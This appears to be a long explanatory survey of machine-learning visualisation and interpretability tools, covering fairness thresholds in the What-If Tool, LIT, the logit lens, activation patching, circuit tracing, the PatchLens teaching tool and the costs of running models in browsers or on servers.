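With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the model predicts high income for 12 men and two women. It correctly identifies nine of the 12 men who actually have high incomes, or 75%, but only two of the four women who do, or 50%. Equal opportunity requires it to identify 75% of these women too, or three of the four, so the threshold for women has to fall to 0.4. Demographic parity requires it to predict high income for 12 women, the same number as for men, so the threshold for women has to fall to 0.3.

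| Strategy | Threshold for men | Threshold for women | Predicted high income, men / women | High earners found, men / women | Errors among 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% / 10% | 75% / 50% | 8 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% / 25% | 75% / 75% | 9 |
| Demographic parity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 60% / 60% | 75% / 100% | 14 |

In this example, the only thresholds that satisfy both definitions exactly are those that predict high income for everybody or for nobody. The model can be equally accurate for both groups only if it predicts high income for all 20 men and uses a threshold of 0.3 for women. Its accuracy is then 60% for each group, down from 70% for men and 90% for women with a single threshold.

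The tool finds such thresholds by trial and error. For demographic parity, it tries every threshold for one group in steps of 0.01, pairs each with the threshold for the other group that gives the closest share of positive predictions, and keeps the pair with the fewest errors. It weights the errors by the cost ratio.

The gap between the thresholds is much larger with the real census data than in the example. At a threshold of 0.5, the linear model predicts high income for 28% of men and 10% of women. Google PAIR reports that demographic parity requires thresholds of 0.78 for men and 0.12 for women, after which the model predicts high income for 16% of each group. This change increases false negatives among men and false positives among women.

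Thresholds like these could do good or harm if a lender used them. The Philadelphia Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, examined a lower credit-score threshold for neighbourhoods with low and moderate incomes. More of the creditworthy people there would get loans, but more borrowers overall would default. The lender would also have to use sensitive information, in this case where applicants live, to decide which threshold applies.

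Google PAIR writes that there is "no silver bullet" for fairness, and mentions better training data and changes to the training process as alternatives to adjusting thresholds afterwards. Weinberger, an independent writer who spent time with the team but speaks only for himself, thinks that people, not computers, should choose between the conflicting definitions of fairness, and that the tool should let them see the trade-offs.

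This is a reasonable defence of offering five buttons instead of one, but it leaves the hardest part to the user. All five strategies treat the recorded answers as correct, and a lender's past decisions may themselves have been unfair. The measures also apply only to groups and, as a University of Washington lesson points out, don't show whether the model treats individuals within a group fairly. In the example, a practitioner could achieve demographic parity while approving loans for the wrong women.

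### What the tool accepts, and whether it still works

The What-If Tool home page lists tables, images and text as supported data. The model can sort examples into two or more classes, or predict a number. In a notebook, users can connect almost any model by wrapping it in a short Python function. In TensorBoard, Google's dashboard for machine-learning projects, the model normally has to run on a separate server.

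In the What-If Tool, users can edit an image only by replacing it with another, and the tool doesn't draw partial dependence plots for images. The fairness strategies require a binary classifier.

The size of the data set matters too, because the browser holds all loaded records in memory. Wexler and colleagues chose this design partly to protect sensitive data, which an organisation may not be allowed to send to a remote server. In 2019, they estimated that an ordinary laptop could handle about 100,000 records with 10 to 100 features each, or about 2,000 images of 78 by 64 pixels. Wexler (2021), in *WIT 1.8.0 launched*, announced that the tool could now handle ten times as many data points, up to hundreds of thousands for simple tables. For images, Google PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a limit of a few hundred, depending on their size. A practitioner with millions of customers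 therefore has to load a sample, which is most likely to leave out rare groups and close counterfactuals.

Development has effectively stopped. The latest release, version 1.8.1, dates from October 2021, according to the software index RepositoryStats, and PyPI offers the same release of *witwidget*, the notebook version. When a user asked for a new feature in November 2022, Wexler replied on the discussion list that the team had "no plans" to add any. The release notes for TensorBoard 2.13 describe the What-If Tool as "unsupported" and direct its users to the Learning Interpretability Tool, a newer Google project, to avoid compatibility errors.

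The code is still public and was updated as recently as 27 November 2025, according to Good First Issue's *PAIR-code/what-if-tool*, which also lists 93 open issues. TensorFlow's *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard* still has instructions for opening the tool in TensorBoard, although newer versions of TensorBoard direct users elsewhere. Anyone who wants to use the tool on their own model in 2026 is better off trying the notebook version, which may need older versions of its dependencies.

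## Research tools for model internals, and adapting them for beginners

The Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), Google's recommended replacement for the What-If Tool, displays a model's predictions and some of the intermediate computations behind them. Research tools go much further, letting users read a language model's intermediate states, overwrite them and trace how they combine into an answer. Most are meant for people who already know transformers well. PatchLens, which Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) present in a paper of the same name, offers two of the research methods to people with no machine-learning background.

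### What LIT adds to the What-If Tool

LIT was originally only for language models, and the L stood for "Language". In *The Language Interpretability Tool* (2020), Tenney, Wexler and colleagues wanted to show practitioners their data, the model's predictions and possible reasons for those predictions on one screen. Wexler was also the lead author of the What-If Tool's paper, and LIT keeps many of that tool's functions, such as editing an example, comparing two models and measuring errors by group. It adds displays of attention for every layer and head, a three-dimensional map of the model's embeddings, and salience maps, which colour each word by an estimate of how much it contributed to the prediction.

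In one example, Tenney and colleagues tested whether a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative could handle negation. They found 56 reviews containing "not", and the model classified all of them correctly. For the review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", the salience map highlighted "not" and "ultimate". The model's prediction became strongly positive when they removed "not", and mildly positive when they instead replaced "ultimate" with "worst". The salience map helped identify which words to change, but testing their effect required editing the sentence and running the model again, as in the What-If Tool.

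Using LIT on a new model requires a short Python script. In 2020, the page could handle about 10,000 examples at once. LIT can only show what the model supplies, so it can't display attention for a model that returns only predictions. Google's *Prompt debugging with LIT* now presents the tool as a way to improve prompts for language models and to involve non-technical colleagues. Those colleagues can use the page without programming, but someone else has to set it up and will probably have to explain it.

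### Reading a layer as words

LIT's maps and colours give little idea of what any one vector contains. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, turns a language model's intermediate vectors into words. Researchers call the vector that a token carries from block to block its residual stream. Normally, the model converts this vector into scores for possible next tokens only after the last block. The logit lens does the conversion early. If h is a token's vector after some block, the lens computes

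softmax(W · norm(h)),

where norm is the model's final rescaling step and W is the grid of weights that it normally uses to produce its output, known as the unembedding matrix.

Suppose a model has vectors of only two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, with weights of (1, 2) for "France", (2, 1) for "Paris" and (2, −1) for "Rome". Leaving out the rescaling, the lens might give these readings for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in":

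| Where the lens reads the vector | Vector | France | Paris | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a middle block | (0.2, 1.0) | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| After the last block | (2.0, 1.0) | 24% | 67% | 9% |

The numbers are invented, but real models often show a similar progression, with loosely related or odd tokens in early layers and the final answer in late ones. Lincroft and colleagues warn against reading the rows as a train of thought, because later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highly in the middle layers, and information the model relies on may never appear among the top tokens.

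The lens also uses W at layers for which W was never trained. InTraVisTo, a research tool from the Polytechnic University of Milan and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, is designed to reduce this problem. Many models use one grid of weights to turn tokens into vectors and another to turn vectors back into tokens. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) found that the input grid gives more readable results in early layers and the output grid in late ones. By default, their tool blends the two according to depth. At block 8 of a 32-block model, the blend is three-quarters input grid and one-quarter output grid.

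InTraVisTo displays the results as a heat map with a column for each token and a row for each layer. The input enters at the bottom and the prediction comes out at the top. Users can choose which part of each block to read, which decoding method to apply, and whether the colours represent probability, uncertainty or the size of a component's contribution. InTraVisTo also has a Sankey diagram, like the one in Transformer Explainer, but here a band's width shows the estimated influence of one component on another. The estimate depends mainly on the length of the vector each component adds, and a long vector doesn't necessarily have much effect on the answer.

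Brunello and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a mistake by Mistral 7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. Asked to reverse the digits of 13843234, the model wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping an 8 and a 3. The heat map showed an 8 in the MLP output at block 29 of 32, at the position where the model then wrote 3. They guessed that the model had computed the right digit but failed to carry it through to the output.

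To test this, they used a feature called embedding injection, which removes one token's direction from a vector and puts in another's:

new h = h + (h · e_old)(e_new − e_old),

where e_old and e_new are the two tokens' embeddings, scaled to length 1. If h is (3, 1), e_old is (1, 0) and e_new is (0, 1), the new vector is (0, 4). Injecting an 8 in place of the 3 put the digits in the right order, but the model then added an extra 3 at the end. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the injected vector disturbed later tokens because it was not one the model had produced itself at that layer. The experiment is also weak support for their guess. Pushing an 8 into the network shortly before the output would probably make the model write 8 whatever had caused the mistake.

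InTraVisTo requires no programming, and Brunello and colleagues hope it will help people without a technical background. But they report no trial with such people, and the main control panel offers choices such as "KL Divergence proportion" and several kinds of embedding normalisation. Someone who doesn't already know these terms is unlikely to choose well.

### Copying an activation from one prompt to another

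Activation patching takes the replacement vector from a real run of the same model on a different prompt. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model continues with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome". The Eiffel Tower prompt is the source and the Colosseum prompt is the target. The experiment takes three runs:

1. The model processes the source prompt, and the program saves its activations.
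2. The model processes the target prompt normally and predicts "Rome".
3. The model processes the target prompt again, but at one layer and one token the program replaces the activation with the saved one from the source. The rest of the run continues from there.

If the third run produces "Paris", the copied activation carried enough information to change the answer. If it still produces "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. The logit lens can show that a vector resembles the word "Paris", while patching tests whether the model's output depends on the vector's contents.

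The prompts should differ as little as possible. If the source were "My favourite French painter lived in", a change in the output might come from the topic, the grammar or the landmark, and the experiment couldn't show which. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that run such experiments, calls the source a counterfactual prompt. The What-If Tool uses the term differently, and its nearest counterfactual is a similar record with a different prediction.

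### Tracing an answer through a graph

Someone who patches by hand has to guess where to look. Anthropic's circuit-tracing method instead maps routes through the model that may have led to its answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a substitute for the model's MLPs, made up of millions of features. These are units that are mostly inactive and often respond to something a person can recognise, such as the word "digital". For a given prompt, they then calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and draw the result as an attribution graph, with features as nodes and contributions as links.

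A short prompt can produce millions of links. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains, but a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so the interface lets researchers follow one path at a time. They can click a node to see text that activates the feature, label it, and combine features with the same role into a "supernode".

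Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the public release of the code and an interactive version on Neuronpedia, an open-source interpretability site that Johnny Lin created. Visitors can type a prompt and get a graph within seconds. Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June 2025, according to Lin's *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025).

Two months later, the site added a way to strengthen or suppress features inside a graph. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) demonstrates it with the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph suggests that the model gets from Dallas to Texas and then combines Texas with the idea of a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features changed the output to "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" features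 changed it to "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature produced "Sacramento". Lin calls the first two results strong evidence, but not proof, that the model follows the steps in the graph.

This is much easier to follow than a heat map, but a beginner could trust it too much. A language model writes most of the feature labels on Neuronpedia, and some are wrong. For one feature, an older labelling method produced a description that mixed locations, political words and code, while a newer method produced "cities". The graph also shows how the substitute works, not the original model. On varied test prompts, the best substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only half the time. For each graph, the program adds corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but the two models may still reach that output in different ways.

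The original method also doesn't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026), Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced graphs that include attention, for one small model.

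Neuronpedia also lets visitors search more than 50 million features and other vectors, and chat with a model while changing its activations. Its models include GPT-2 and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B (70 billion weights).

### Separate tools or shared methods

The differences between these tools and those for learners go well beyond the difficulty of the subject.

| | Teaching tools | Research tools |
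|---|---|---|
| Model size | Usually small enough for a browser, such as GPT-2 with 12 blocks | Often billions of weights, such as Mistral 7B with 32 blocks |
| Choice of input | A fixed example, or the learner's own picture or short text | The user's own prompts or data set |
| Guidance | Notes and tours on the page | Mostly papers, videos and code notebooks |
| Vocabulary | Explained as it comes up | Terms such as "entropy" and "transcoder", often unexplained |
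| Density of display | One block or calculation at a time | Every layer and token at once, or hundreds of nodes |
| What a result applies to | Most models of the same type | One model and one prompt, until the user tests more |

The last difference is how widely the lessons apply. Transformer Explainer teaches the design, so a learner who works through its attention formula learns something true of almost every transformer. A researcher who finds that a "Texas" feature matters has learned something about only one model, and perhaps only about one sentence.

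There is a good case for giving researchers and beginners separate tools. Researchers need dense displays because they are looking for patterns nobody has pointed out to them, and InTraVisTo would be much less useful to them without its options. They also know that one striking example proves little, whereas beginners usually don't, and even practitioners tend to trust such tools too much. Neuronpedia partly takes this approach. In *Gemma Scope 2*, its demonstration of safety-related features, it advises newcomers to start with an older page that has "more beginner-friendly" demos.

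One reason to open research methods to everyone is that teaching tools leave some questions unanswered. Transformer Explainer shows how attention works in general, but a learner can't use it to find out which internal states a model's answer of "Paris" depended on. People from other fields may also ask questions that specialists would not. Lin and colleagues describe how Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, took a systems biology method for finding recurring patterns in networks and applied it to attribution graphs. Anthropic gives a more urgent reason, which is that understanding of how AI works lags far behind progress in what it can do.

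Both arguments are sound, and they conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly about interfaces and the second about access to methods and models. Some of Neuronpedia's newer pages already combine the two. *Jacobian Lens* introduces a successor to the logit lens with a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a demo that describes activations in ordinary sentences, offers ready-made scenarios alongside an open-ended chat. PatchLens goes further by redesigning the experiment itself for beginners.

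### Thirteen philosophers try the logit lens

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students at a summer school, none of whom had a background in machine-learning research. The students worked through a tutorial in a code notebook, applied the logit lens to a Llama model with eight billion weights, and then explored questions of their own.

Ten students completed this exploration, and nine found signs of something potentially interesting. One looked for gender stereotypes with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". The word "steward" ranked highly in several intermediate readings before the model's final prediction, "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Another tested rhymes with a "roses are red" poem and saw fragments that nearly rhymed, such as "aroo", before the final rhyme. These are good questions that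 a specialist might not have thought of.

The students had more trouble interpreting their results. The student who had found "steward" was unsure how to draw general conclusions about the model. Another produced so many versions of a prompt that there were too many graphs to look at. Several wanted to test whether the model used what the lens displayed, which is the purpose of patching. Most knew little about heat maps and struggled to connect the rows and columns with the path of a vector through the model.

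The students were also surprised that the model predicts a next token after every word of the prompt, not just at the end. Chatbots don't show these predictions, and an unplanned discussion of them took up much of the session. Some students, mainly those who had been the most confident at the start, left less confident that they could explain how language models work. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as better self-assessment, since the same students were making competent observations. This is plausible, but the workshop had no test of understanding that could confirm it.

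From the workshop and earlier research, they identified five challenges and designed a response to each:

| Challenge | Response in PatchLens |
|---|---|
| Activations have no readable form, and novices struggle with the usual plots | A grid of tokens laid out by position and layer |
| Running a method is only one part of an experiment | Guided activities before independent use |
| A beginner can't tell an informative result from a malfunction | Prompts on the guided path that the activity's author has already checked |
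| The output doesn't show how limited a conclusion it supports | Plain explanations beside each view |
| The model behaves differently from a chatbot | Larger models, and opening slides about the differences |

Choosing a prompt for the logit lens takes care, even in a tool that requires no code. The lens works best when the next token is a single, predictable word. A prompt that ends with a complete sentence yields punctuation, and a long answer yields only a fragment such as "co". Even a space at the end of the prompt can change the prediction.

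### Dragging a cell from one prompt to another

The PatchLens grid has a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the token that the logit lens ranks highest there, with darker shading for a higher probability, and arrows show which way information moves. About 8 to 12 layers fit on the screen. The largest model available has 126, so users can collapse groups of layers or display only every second one.

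Clicking a cell opens a list of its ten highest-ranked tokens. The page also highlights the earlier tokens and layers that could have influenced the cell, which are above it and to its left. The attention mask described earlier rules out influence from anything below. A learner can look along a row to watch one prediction develop from layer to layer, or down a column to see that the model makes a prediction for every token.

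To patch, the learner enters two prompts and drags a cell from the source grid to the same layer of the target grid. In their example, Lincroft and colleagues use a Llama model with 70 billion weights and add "the city of" to the end of both landmark prompts. They drag the layer-20 cell for "Tower" onto the cell for "um", the last of the four tokens that make up "Colosseum". A third grid shows the inserted cell in blue, the later cells whose values changed in purple and the unaffected cells in pink. The model now predicts "Paris" instead of "Rome".

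Dragging a cell copies an entire vector, which the words in the cell describe only roughly. In the layer-20 cell for "Tower", "France" ranked first and "Paris" third, yet copying the cell made the model answer "Paris". Lincroft and colleagues' description of learners as manipulating the same tokens they read is therefore a helpful starting point, but not quite accurate.

A guided activity opens with slides explaining that the model differs from the assistants people know. The activity for the later study also taught that producing more text takes another run and that the model can draw only on its weights and the prompt. Each unit gives the learner a task, explains the idea behind it and supplies prompts to run. Hints appear only on request, starting with where to look and ending by loading an experiment that works. Each unit finishes by suggesting that the learner try a prompt of their own.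 Instructors can write new activities without programming.

PatchLens uses the plain logit lens, although newer versions, including the Jacobian lens, can be more faithful. Researchers have to fit those versions separately to each model, a step that would need explaining to beginners. The plain version works on any model the tool offers and repeats a calculation the model already performs. It is a reasonable choice for teaching, provided learners know the readings are approximate.

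Lincroft and colleagues call PatchLens the first browser tool to offer both methods on large models to non-experts. The claim depends on the words "both" and "non-experts". NDIF (2025), which runs the remote service behind PatchLens, had already released Workbench, an interface that lets users explore a model with 405 billion weights and requires no code. InTraVisTo and Neuronpedia also let users change a model's internal state with a mouse. PatchLens's more important novelty is the teaching material around the experiment.

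### A poor score and two declined requests

Ten philosophy graduate students from a later summer school tried the first complete version. After a short introduction from an instructor, they spent two hours with the tool and a worksheet. Nine completed the System Usability Scale. Their scores ranged from 32.5 to 75 and averaged 51.9, well below the benchmark of 68. ViT-Explainer averaged 90.4, but its six participants were computer science students, so the two scores can't be compared fairly. Because only nine students responded, Lincroft and colleagues used the score to look for problems rather than as a reliable measurement.

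The students could use the interface but needed outside help to navigate it. Several had already forgotten the difference between the logit lens and patching, so the team moved the guidance into the tool and linked an explanation of each method to the view where the learner needs it. Two students had lost confidence after prompts ending in a space produced misleading results, so the team made the tool clean up these spaces automatically. Such bugs are particularly harmful for beginners because nothing on the screen distinguishes them from strange behavior in the model itself.

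Two students found the PatchLens screen crowded, but Lincroft and colleagues kept the dense grid because it shows how predictions develop across all the layers at once. They made the final prediction easier to spot instead. Participants in a later study of 61 people also complained about the layout. That study was inconclusive on whether PatchLens taught more than Transformer Explainer.

Students had also asked to patch several places at once. Lincroft and colleagues refused because they thought this would make the experiment harder to understand. If a learner replaces three activations and the answer changes, any one of them could be responsible, or the change might require all three.

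### What one patch can establish

Even a single, carefully chosen patch supports only a narrow conclusion. In the example, replacing the activation for "um" with the layer 20 activation for "Tower" changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The "Tower" activation therefore carried enough information to change the answer, but this doesn't show that the model stores the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 20. The same information may be present at layers 15 and 25, and patching those layers might change the answer too. The result also doesn't show that layer 20 would matter for the Taj Mahal and Big Ben.

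The results of some patches are certain in advance. If a learner copies the last-layer activation of the final token, "of", the model must answer "Paris", because it computes its prediction from that vector alone. Copying the last-layer activation for "Tower" can't change the answer, because no later attention head can carry the information to the final token. Replacing a token's vector before the first block has the same effect as typing a different token. Patching the middle layers is more informative, but a beginner who drags cells at random can't tell this from the result.

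Researchers deal with the problem by repeating the experiment across layers, tokens and prompt pairs. The 70-billion-weight Llama model has 80 layers and splits the Colosseum prompt into ten tokens, so testing every combination of layer and token would take 800 patched runs for this pair of prompts, and 80,000 for a hundred pairs of the same length. Researchers usually plot where patches change the answer and how consistently they do so. The workshop students found this kind of plot hard to read.

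Lincroft and colleagues wanted PatchLens to state such limits beside each result, because learners may not connect an earlier warning with what they are looking at. They acknowledge that the current version does this only partly. Learners can get some idea of how widely a result holds by repeating the drag at a few other layers and then with other landmarks, although the screen has room for only one patched run at a time.

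## Where the model should run: browser, server or stored recording

PatchLens opens in a browser, but its 70-billion-weight model runs on remote machines, which programmers call server-side computation. Transformer Explainer runs the much smaller GPT-2 in the learner's own browser, which is called client-side computation. AnimatedLLM, another page about language models, runs no model and instead replays values that its makers recorded earlier. Where the model runs affects which models a page can show, what visitors can try and who pays for the computing.

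### How a browser runs a model

A trained model consists of its weights and a list of operations to perform with them. To run one client-side, the browser downloads both, copies the weights into memory, turns the visitor's input into numbers and performs the operations in order. The website's server does no further computation after the download.

A page can do the arithmetic in JavaScript, the usual programming language of web pages, but this is slow. WebAssembly is a compact, low-level code that browsers can run almost as fast as an installed program. Both normally use the computer's main processor. WebGL and WebGPU give the page access to the graphics processor, which performs thousands of simple calculations at once. This suits neural networks well because many of their calculations are independent. For example, multiplying one of GPT-2's vectors by a 768-by-768 grid takes 589,824 multiplications,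 and none of the 768 results depends on the others.

WebGL is an interface for drawing, so a machine-learning library has to store its numbers as images and treat each calculation as colouring pixels. The newer WebGPU also supports general calculations directly.

Few developers write their own code for running models in the browser. GAN Lab and CNN Explainer use TensorFlow.js, a Google library that can both train and run models. Kahng and colleagues, one of whom was a lead developer of the library, relied on its WebGL support to train GANs quickly enough for a live display. They still had to limit the computation, and chose GAN Lab's two divergence measures partly because they require little of it. Transformer Explainer uses ONNX Runtime Web, which runs models saved in ONNX, a file format for moving models between machine-learning frameworks.

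### From 80 kilobytes to 810 gigabytes

The size of a model is roughly

number of weights × bytes per weight.

CNN Explainer's network has 19,920 weights and biases. Stored as standard 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each, they take up about 80 kilobytes, less than many photographs on the web.

The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, which take up roughly 500 megabytes at 32 bits each. Its 12 blocks have about 7.1 million weights each, or 85 million in total. The embeddings for its 50,257 tokens add 38.6 million, and the position vectors another 0.8 million. GPT-2 uses the same grid of weights for its token embeddings and its output, so a converted file that stored this grid twice would be about 154 megabytes larger.

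| Model | Weights | Size at 32 bits | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits | Download at 4 bits, 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN Explainer's network | 19,920 | 80 kB | 40 kB | 10 kB | Almost instant |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 496 MB | 248 MB | 62 MB | 5 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 32 GB | 16 GB | 4 GB | 5 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 280 GB | 140 GB | 35 GB | 47 minutes |
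| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 1,620 GB | 810 GB | 203 GB | 4.5 hours |

Developers usually distribute the Llama models at 16 bits per weight. At that precision, the 70-billion-weight version is too large for the memory of almost any personal computer. At four bits per weight it would fit on a few expensive ones, but the web page would take 47 minutes to load, and hardly anyone would wait that long.

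A running model also needs memory for its activations, and training takes much more. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) presents the Little Language Machine, a page where students train small transformers on their own computers through WebGPU or WebGL. Its smallest model needs 240 megabytes of memory, although its two million weights would take up only eight megabytes at 32 bits each. Most of the difference probably comes from training, because backpropagation needs saved activations and a gradient for every weight. The page can still run on typical student laptops and Chromebooks. One of its larger models has four million weights, about a thirtieth as many as GPT-2.

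### What lower precision changes

Quantisation means storing each weight in fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 different values. If a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7, the program can store each weight as a whole number from −8 to 7 and multiply it by 0.1 to recover the approximate weight. A weight of 0.234 becomes 2, which the program reads back as 0.2. With eight bits, the whole numbers run from −128 to 127 and the multiplier can be 0.00625. The same weight then becomes 37, which converts back to about 0.231.

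The program also has to store the multipliers. If each group of 32 weights shares one 16-bit multiplier, the multipliers add half a bit per weight, and the 70-billion-weight Llama grows from 35 to about 39 gigabytes.

Many of the rounding errors cancel out when the model adds up hundreds of products, so a quantised model often behaves much like the original. A learner who wants to know how attention works loses nothing if a score is 0.73 instead of 0.74. The difference can matter to a researcher, because rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model ranks first, and a patching experiment may give different results on the quantised model and the original.

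### Delivering GPT-2 to a visitor

Transformer Explainer displays GPT-2's intermediate values as well as its predictions, so Cho and colleagues used a version from nanoGPT, Karpathy's compact code for such models, that let them extract those values. They converted the model from PyTorch, a framework for building and training models, to ONNX and split it into small files that the browser downloads in parallel. The browser stores the files in IndexedDB, a database on the visitor's computer, so returning visitors don't have to download the model again.

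The first visit can still be slow. A 500-megabyte download takes 40 seconds at 100 megabits per second and almost seven minutes at 10. The page comes with five example prompts and their stored intermediate values. Visitors can explore these recordings during the download and only have to wait if they want to enter their own text.

The local copy does not help a class opening the page for the first time. If 300 students each download 500 megabytes over a shared connection of one gigabit per second, the total of 150 gigabytes would take 20 minutes. A lecturer could avoid this wait by asking students to open the page the day before.

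### The What-If Tool's different modes

The What-If Tool has to work with models its makers have never seen, many of which have not been converted to run in a browser, so it offers several ways to connect a model.

| Mode | Where the model runs | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| TensorBoard | Normally on a model server running TensorFlow Serving | The server's address, the model's name and a data file |
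| Notebook with a model server | On a server running TensorFlow Serving | The server's address, the model's name and the data |
| Notebook with an Estimator, an older TensorFlow format | In the notebook | The Estimator, a description of its inputs and the data |
| Notebook with a cloud model | On Google's Cloud AI Platform | The project's and model's names and the data |
| Notebook with a Python function | Wherever the function runs it | The function and the data |
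| No model | Nowhere | Data, with stored predictions if available |
| Web demo | On a page with a model already loaded | Nothing |

The server can run on the user's own computer. In TensorFlow's example, the user starts TensorFlow Serving there and enters the address "localhost:8500". The records can then stay on that computer, but using a model on Cloud AI Platform requires sending them to Google.

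Wexler and colleagues' What-If Tool holds records in the browser's memory, which keeps them private only while the user is just looking at them. To get a prediction, the tool has to send the records to the model, wherever it is running.

The Python function is the most flexible option. According to PAIR's *Getting Started in Notebooks*, the tool gives the function a list of records, and the function returns a prediction for each. The function can call a model in the same notebook or pass the records to a company's internal service. It can also return attributions if the user can calculate them. PAIR suggests loading about 10,000 records in a notebook, a tenth of Wexler and colleagues' estimate for simple tables.

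Some of the tool's charts require many predictions. With the walkthrough's 5,000 census records, a global partial dependence plot needs 50,000 predictions for one feature, and twice as many if the user compares two models. A linear model can make these predictions almost immediately, but a large model on a shared server might be slow or expensive.

Without a model, the tool can still show stored predictions, which are enough for tables of errors and for trying different thresholds. It can't draw partial dependence plots or update a prediction when a user edits an applicant's age, because both require new scores.

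The web demos suit people who only want to try the tool. PAIR's *Take the What-If Tool for a spin!* offers five, including income prediction, smile detection and a model that imitates COMPAS, a system for predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes. PAIR says visitors can use these trained models "right in the browser", which may or may not mean that the browser computes the predictions. The demos need no setup, but visitors who want to test their own model have to use a notebook or TensorBoard.

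### Sharing one copy of a large model

PatchLens gets its models from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs large open models for researchers. Lincroft and colleagues explain that the service separates the description of an experiment from the machines that run it. For a patch, the description would list the two prompts, the activation to save, where to insert it and which results to return. NDIF's machines, which already have the model in memory, run the experiment and send back the results.

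The main advantage of a server is that many people can use one copy of the weights. At 16 bits, the Llama model with 405 billion weights needs at least 11 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting memory for activations. A class of 30 can share the 11 processors that a single learner would need, although the students may have to wait for one another.

A server can also reduce how much data the browser receives. The 70-billion-weight Llama has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. For a ten-token prompt, one vector per token and layer makes 800 vectors, or about 6.6 million numbers, which take up 13 megabytes at 16 bits each. If the server applies the logit lens, it can send a short list of words for each vector instead, and the browser doesn't need the unembedding matrix, which has about a billion weights.

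PatchLens offers models from GPT-2 up to the 405-billion-weight Llama. Lincroft and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the tool dependent on a service that other projects may not be able to use. TransforLearn has a similar but smaller weakness because it also needs a server.

### Replaying a recording

*AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) describes a web page that animates stored output from several open models. The developers ran the models on prompts they chose by hand and saved the resulting tokens and probabilities in text files, which the page replays. Any ordinary web server can host the page, and it also works on phones. Two of its four views show text generation, and the other two show how a model learns from text, which Transformer Explainer does not cover.

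AnimatedLLM has examples in English, Czech, French, Ukrainian and Chinese, so learners can see how a model splits different languages into tokens. GPT-2 would be a poor choice for a live multilingual demonstration because its training text was overwhelmingly English.

A recording that contains only tokens and probabilities is about as small for a huge model as for GPT-2. Lincroft and colleagues' description of AnimatedLLM as covering "frontier-scale models" seems too generous. Kasner and Dušek list Olmo 3, Aya Expanse, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and GPT-2 without giving sizes, and the text-only versions of Llama 3.2 have only one or three billion weights. Recordings would also work for far larger models, as long as someone could run them once.

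The main limitation of a recording is that it contains only what its makers decided to try. If a learner could choose among three tokens at each of 20 steps, the page would need recordings of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different texts. But if the recording includes the logits, the browser can calculate the probabilities for any temperature without running the model. It needs the model again only when the learner chooses a token that leads to an unrecorded text.

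Teachers have more freedom than learners because Kasner and Dušek provide Python scripts for recording other prompts and models. A lecturer with access to a suitable computer can use them to prepare examples for a particular class.

Diffusion Explainer applies a similar approach to Stable Diffusion, an image generator with about a billion weights. Visitors can change the generator's settings and watch the effect on the image step by step, but Cho and colleagues count it among the tools that rely on pre-selected examples. Recording every combination of just ten prompts, four random starting points and five values of one other setting would produce 200 sequences, or 10,000 images at 50 steps each.

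### What each arrangement costs

| | Browser | Server | Stored recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Up to a few billion weights on a good computer | Hundreds of billions of weights | Any model the makers can run once |
| Visitor's own input | Yes | Yes | No |
| Waiting time | Possibly a long first download, then little delay | No model download, but network delays and perhaps a queue | Usually very short |
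| Privacy | Input can stay on the visitor's computer | Input goes to whoever runs the server | No input to protect |
| Running cost | File hosting, with large downloads for some models | Machines that have to stay on | File hosting |
| Many users at once | Each visitor supplies a computer | The server's capacity sets the limit | Easy to support |
| After funding ends | The page can move to another host | The model stops when the server does | The page can move to another host |

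Running a model in the browser can keep visitors' data private, but the page can still report what they do. Pope and Tedre's page sends no data to outside servers and can work offline, which matters for schools. GAN Lab also trains entirely in the browser, but its makers recorded thousands of visitors' clicks for their study.

Running the model in the browser also means giving visitors its weights. This is no problem for GPT-2, whose weights are already public. A bank might not want to publish its loan model, because competitors could copy it and applicants could test invented answers until they found a set that would get a loan approved. Running the model on a server can keep the weights private, but applicants then have to send their personal data to the server.

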